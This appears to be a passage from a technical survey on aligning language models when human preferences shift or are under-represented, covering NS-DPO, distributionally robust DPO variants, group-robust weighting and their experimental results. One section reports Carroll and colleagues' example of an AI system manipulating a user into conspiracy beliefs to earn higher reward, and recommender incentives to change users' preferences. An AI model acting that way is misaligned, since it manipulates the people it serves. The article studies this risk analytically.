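In the harmlessness tests, Son and colleagues gave NS-DPO an advantage by setting $\gamma$ from the date of the preference change, which a developer may not know. Their formula, $1-\ln(100)/(100-t_{\text{change}})$, gives 0.91 for a change 50 steps before the end and 0.77 for one 20 steps before. The UltraFeedback and survey tests used $\gamma = 0.95$ throughout, so they are better evidence of how NS-DPO performs when the developer doesn't know when preferences changed.

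Accuracy here is also weak evidence of what the model would write. A pair counts as correct if training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response by any amount, so the response that went from 1% to 2.7% at the start would count as a success. NS-DPO can identify the current preference without producing a policy that follows it, because the reference and $\beta$ restrain the policy exactly as before. A developer could combine the discount with a newer reference or a larger budget, but the experiments didn't test this.

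### Whose preferences should count?

COPR treats old preferences as limits on learning new ones, while NS-DPO treats them as outdated evidence, and neither approach is right in general. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Her latest preference is clear, but she had foreseen it and asked the assistant not to follow it.

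Carroll and colleagues formalise the problem by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. A developer then has to decide which standards to use, and each obvious choice can go wrong.

One choice is to score every action by the person's preferences at that moment. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. Ten in a row total 800, so the best policy under this scoring is to convert him. By his original preferences, the same ten would total −1,000. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement over time have the same incentive to change their users'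 preferences.

Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences removes the reward for converting Bob, but it can lock in whatever he believed when the developer collected the labels. If Bob already believes in conspiracies, the highest-scoring policy keeps showing them to him. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences might likewise encourage unhealthy thought patterns that the user would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues consider scoring by initial preferences one possible reading of ordinary reward modelling, in which the developer first learns a reward and then optimises it. A reference policy and a limit on forgetting can add to the lock-in.

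"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of combining a person's preferences over time. All eight either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour. Rewards and transitions alone don't determine whether influence is undesirable, because the same ones can describe someone drawn into conspiracy theories or someone who seems to benefit from the influence.

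Son and colleagues place NS-DPO between these options. It prioritises the preferences people hold at the time of training, but the model stays fixed afterwards, so later users get a model aligned with past preferences. Because NS-DPO uses a fixed dataset and doesn't optimise over long interactions, it gives the model little direct incentive to change anyone's mind. The dataset can still include preferences from people whose minds an earlier model has changed.

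The reason preferences changed matters more than when they changed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* raises the case of people who revise a judgment after following the model's advice. Their later judgment is better informed, so it is reasonable to discount the old labels and allow a larger divergence budget where the reference policy disagrees with the new ones. If the model itself may have caused the change, the new labels may partly reflect its behaviour. Before replacing the old labels, a developer should compare the new ones with the judgments of people who haven't used the model.

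## Can a worst-case dual protect people whose preferences are under-represented?

Giving old comparisons less weight does not help people who supplied few comparisons at any time. If they make up 10% of the labellers and the model fits everyone else well, the average loss can be low even if the model fits them badly. Distributionally robust optimisation trains on a less favourable mix of data. It finds the distribution of comparisons on which the model's loss is highest, among all those within a distance $\rho$ (the radius) of the observed one, and minimises that loss.

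The method can give a minority more weight without anyone having to identify its members. But it does this by raising the weight of comparisons with a high loss, including labellers' mistakes.

### The Gibbs formula applied to data

Let $P$ be the observed distribution of comparisons, $\ell$ the model's loss on each one, and $Q$ any other distribution. With KL divergence as the distance, the worst-case loss is

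$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$$

This is the constrained problem behind RLHF with new names. $Q$ takes the place of the policy, the observed data that of the reference policy, and the loss that of the reward. Let $\tau$ be the multiplier (it has nothing to do with the earlier limit on harm). The derivation of the Gibbs policy then gives the worst distribution for each $\tau$:

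$$Q_\tau(z)=\frac{P(z)\,e^{\ell(z)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]}$$

Taking logarithms and averaging under $Q_\tau$ shows that $\mathbb{E}_{Q_\tau}[\ell]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_\tau\|P)$ equals $\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\tau}]$. Adding $\tau\rho$ gives the dual function, whose minimum is the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\tau>0}\;\Big\{\tau\rho+\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]\Big\}$$

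There is no duality gap when the radius is positive, because the observed data are at distance zero from themselves and so satisfy Slater's condition. $Q_\tau$ shifts weight towards comparisons with a high loss, much as the Gibbs policy shifts probability towards responses with a high reward.

Suppose 90% of people have a loss of 0.2 and 10% have a loss of 1.0, so that the average is 0.28. With a radius of 0.1 nats, the best $\tau$ is about 0.70. The minority's weight rises to 0.26 and the worst-case loss is 0.41. Other radii give:

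| Radius (nats) | Minority's weight | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 14.5% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 0.60 |
| 2.3 or more | 100% | 1.00 |

The dual also makes training easier. Training minimises the worst-case loss over policies, and the dual replaces the inner maximum over $Q$ with a minimum over the multiplier $\tau$. Updates to the policy and the multiplier therefore reduce the same quantity, which removes the opposing updates that cause cycling with limits on harm.

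### Two opinions about one prompt

The table holds the losses fixed, but training changes them. Take a prompt with two responses that the reference gives equal probability, and suppose 90% of people always prefer the first and 10% always prefer the second. At $\beta=1$, ordinary DPO gives 90/10. For any mix of opinions, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy matches the mix, and the mix with the highest remaining loss is the most evenly divided one within the radius. The robust policy matches that one:

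| Radius (nats) | Policy | Average loss on the observed data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90/10 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 74/26 | 0.40 |
| 0.51 or more | 50/50 | 0.69 |

A moderate radius gives the minority's response a larger share, but a large radius returns the policy to the reference, which ignores everyone's preferences. When a single policy serves everyone, robustness mostly makes it cautious on prompts where people disagree.

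Now suppose that everyone prefers the first response and 10% of the labels are mistakes. The data are the same as before, so the robust policy is too, and it gives the worse response 26% of the time instead of 10%. A developer can't tell from the losses whether a label reflects a minority preference or a mistake, so methods designed for noisy labels need outside information. For example, a method by Chowdhury and colleagues assumes that the developer knows what fraction of labels are wrong.

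### Robust DPO on simulated shifts

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) turn this into two training methods in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. The first, KLDPO, weights each comparison by $e^{\ell/\tau}$ and then takes an ordinary DPO step. (They also subtract the average loss in the exponent, but this cancels when the weights are normalised.) The developer fixes $\tau$, not the radius, so the size of the shift that the method guards against varies with the spread of the losses, much as divergence from the reference varies under a fixed $\beta$. Some of their values of $\tau$ are very small. At $\tau = 0.005$, a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight, so the method as printed comes close to training on only the worst-fitted comparisons.

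The second method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one dataset into another. KL reweighting can't give any weight to a comparison that nobody made, since the divergence would be infinite. The Wasserstein distance allows comparisons to change slightly, so the worst case can include new ones. Searching over all such changes is impractical, and WDPO instead adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

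$$\rho\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i)\big\|^2}$$

The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as comparison $z_i$ changes, so the text must be represented numerically. The approximation holds when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons. That is the scale of sampling error, and the difference between two populations of users can be much larger.

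Even a larger Wasserstein radius wouldn't reveal the preferences of people missing from the data. The worst case moves the data in whatever direction raises the loss most, and the missing people may differ from the labellers in some other direction. If the dataset contains none of a community's views on a medical question, the only way to learn them is to ask its members.

Xu and colleagues tested a preference shift most directly with GPT-2 and a classifier that scores text for emotions. They labelled pairs of responses using a blend of 10% anger and 90% fear, trained models on those labels, and judged them by blends ranging from all fear to all anger. DPO did best near the training blend and much worse as the weight on anger increased, while both robust methods stayed roughly stable.

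Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, repeat this test with a method that generates new responses during training. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the new policy minimises

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

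Here $1/\eta$ acts as the KL coefficient. The loss is zero when the change in log-odds equals $\eta$ times the difference in reward, which is the Gibbs formula with the previous policy as the reference. Sahu and Wells replace the average loss with the worst case within a KL, Wasserstein or chi-squared radius. In a test on 64 prompts, the chi-squared version's reward was the most stable across the blends, ahead of DPO, KLDPO, WDPO and the same regression without robustness.

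These results are hard to interpret because a single blended score produced all the labels, so the data contain no outnumbered group whose comparisons could gain weight. In the regression method, if the policy fits every reward difference exactly, every loss is zero under any weights, so the KL and chi-squared versions have the same optimum as the ordinary one. The gains must therefore come from noise, limited capacity or unfinished training. A plausible explanation is that robust training moves the policy less, which would help under any blend far from the one used in training. Comparing the methods at equal divergence from the reference would test this, and so would adding DPO with a larger $\beta$.

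In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives from a reward model with 19 of them, then scored it on five, some absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. Since that includes objectives the models were trained on, the methods may simply train better at these settings, with or without a shift. Larger models, trained on the reward model's overall score, gave these results on standard benchmarks:

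| Model and method | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion, KLDPO ($\tau=0.005$) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion, KLDPO ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Some of these gains are large, though the 8-billion-parameter model lost 0.08 on MuSR. The comparison doesn't include the models before training, so KLDPO may have improved the models or may only have damaged them less than DPO did. Either way, a mathematics test has little to do with whose preferences a model follows.

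The theory has improved faster than the evidence. Xu and colleagues prove that, for policies that are linear in fixed features, the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks as one over the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Sahu and Wells improve this to one over the square root for their method, the same rate as without robustness. They also found a gap in the earlier proofs, which take a bound for parameters fixed in advance and apply it to parameters chosen using the same data. Both rates describe how quickly training finds the robust optimum, but whether that optimum suits the people who later use the model depends on the radius.

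### How large should the radius be?

The best evidence on this comes from *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025), which is mainly about changes in prompts. It uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in weight. A radius of 0.1 lets the worst case move a tenth of the total weight, so the minority in the first example would go from 10% to 20%.

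They solve for the worst weights within each training batch and apply them to the reward model, PPO or DPO. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on 400,000 comparisons and tested how often each picked the better of two responses in RewardBench, a benchmark on which guessing would score 50%:

| Radius | Average accuracy | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
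| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best radius raised the average by 0.6 points, about the size of the statistical error over five runs. Doubling that radius lowered the average by nearly 12 points, possibly because the worst case puts so much weight on wrong labels. Total variation doesn't cap the weight on any one comparison, so all the weight that moves goes to the comparison with the highest loss in the batch. At a radius of 0.4, that comparison gets more than 40% of the weight, and if the batch contains a wrong label, it will often be the mislabeled one. Mandal and colleagues attribute the drop to requiring robustness to too large a class of shifts, and they didn't add label noise to separate the two explanations.

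DPO worked with much larger radii than PPO, whose best radius was 0.1 on both unfamiliar datasets, MT Bench and HHH Alignment. DPO's accuracy on MT Bench peaked at a radius of 0.4, with 64.4% against 61.1% for ordinary DPO. On HHH Alignment it peaked at 0.8, with 70.6% against 69.2%, and fell to 64.5% at 1.0. A radius tuned on one task can therefore be wrong for another. Robust DPO also improved steadily on the dataset it was trained on, from 60.9% to 64.5%, which protection against a shift cannot explain. Perhaps the extra weight on difficult comparisons just speeds up learning.

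A developer who expects a particular shift can calculate the radius $\rho$. If a minority supplies 10% of the comparisons but makes up half of the users, the two mixes are 0.51 nats apart. If it supplies 1% of the comparisons and makes up 10% of the users, they are 0.14 nats apart. But a developer who knows these shares can weight the minority's comparisons directly and doesn't need a worst case. Developers who don't know the shift do need one, and they have to guess $\rho$. A validation set helps only if it includes the people who are under-represented in the training data.

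Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, fix a small KL radius of 0.01 nats and solve for the best $\tau$ in every batch, which keeps the size of the shift constant. They reweight passages within responses, instead of whole comparisons, during reinforcement learning. Their methods gained up to 4.4 percentage points on a set of competition mathematics problems and took about 17% longer to train. This protects a model against weak steps in its reasoning, rather than protecting people whose preferences are under-represented.

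### Weights for known groups

If the data record who made each comparison, the worst case can be over groups instead of single comparisons. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest. (The method's initials, GRPO, are also those of Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt.)

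The group weights in this method are Lagrange multipliers. Minimising the highest group loss is the same as finding the smallest ceiling $t$ that no group's loss exceeds:

$$\min_{\pi,\,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)\le t\;\text{ for every group }g$$

The Lagrangian is $t+\sum_g\lambda_g(\mathcal{L}_g-t)$. It has a finite minimum over $t$ only if the multipliers sum to 1, and what remains is the weighted loss $\sum_g\lambda_g\mathcal{L}_g$. By complementary slackness, only groups at the ceiling have any weight at the optimum. During training, each group's weight grows by a factor that depends on its loss,

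$$\lambda_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\lambda_g\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_g}}{\sum_{g'}\lambda_{g'}\,e^{\eta\mathcal{L}_{g'}}}$$

and the policy then takes a step on the weighted loss. Ramesh and colleagues estimate $\mathcal{L}_g$ from one comparison at a time and scale it up for small groups, which come up less often.

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to the prompt, and this matters more than the weights. If the model knows which group it is answering, it can give each one a different response, so the groups no longer compete. They prove that the best policy for their robust objective with a fixed reward is then the ordinary Gibbs policy. The weights help in a real network because its capacity is limited and some groups are harder to learn. Without the names, two groups that always disagree about a prompt would get a 50/50 policy, whether the smaller one was 40% of the population or 1%.

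Their main experiment used survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred response to each question was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was a random other option. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the IPO loss, which has a finite target for the margin, and repeated the comparison over five random seeds. The group weights raised accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries.

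The two countries whose weight increased were the ones whose answers the model predicted worst before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order listed, they were Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest datasets. Their problem was evidently that the original model represented them poorly, which giving small groups more weight would not have addressed. That simpler remedy came closer to the robust method in a synthetic test where two groups differed only in size.

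Using each country's most popular answer also leaves out the preferences of everyone there who disagrees with it. A dissenting 40% in Nigeria have no comparisons in this dataset, so no choice of weights can protect them. Dividing people into smaller groups would help, but it requires more personal information and leaves fewer comparisons per group.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, address some of this by setting three separate radii: one for the mix of groups, one for the prompts within a group, and one for the preference labels themselves. The last assumes that up to a fraction $f$ of the labels for a pair could be reversed. If the model favours the labelled choice by a margin $m=\beta h$, the worst-case loss is

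$$\ln(1+e^{-m})+f\,m$$

which is lowest at $m=\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$. With $f=0.1$, the margin stops at 2.2 even if every label agrees, whereas ordinary DPO has no finite target in that case. Separate radii let a developer prepare for a large change in who uses the model without also treating every label as doubtful. They also mean three values to guess instead of one. Jian and Yang's bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's number of comparisons, so more data from the majority doesn't improve it.

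### The highest loss and the strongest claim

A group can have the highest loss because its members disagree among themselves. Suppose people in group A choose the same response 73% of the time and people in group B 95% of the time. With a 50/50 reference and $\beta=1$, no policy can bring A's loss below 0.58, while B's could be as low as 0.20. Once B's loss falls below 0.58, the worst-group objective gives all the weight to A, even though B's loss could still fall. At that point, the model gives B's preferred response only 57% of the time.

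Measuring each group's loss against the lowest it could reach would correct this, if one can estimate that minimum. But the loss would still count disagreements without regard to what is at stake. A group that dislikes the model's sense of humour may have a higher loss than one that gets poor advice about medicines. A group may also have a high loss because the model refuses to help it with something harmful.

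Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective can be too conservative and lower average performance. They suggest minimising a mixture,

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\mathcal{L}_g+\chi\max_g\mathcal{L}_g$$

where $\mu_g$ are fixed weights and $\chi$ lies between 0 and 1. They leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. The fixed weights let a developer favour a group for reasons that the loss doesn't capture, such as its dependence on the model for medical advice. Latham and Moharrami's minimum level of welfare for a protected group goes further, because it holds even when some other group has the higher loss. In both cases someone has to name the group and defend the choice.
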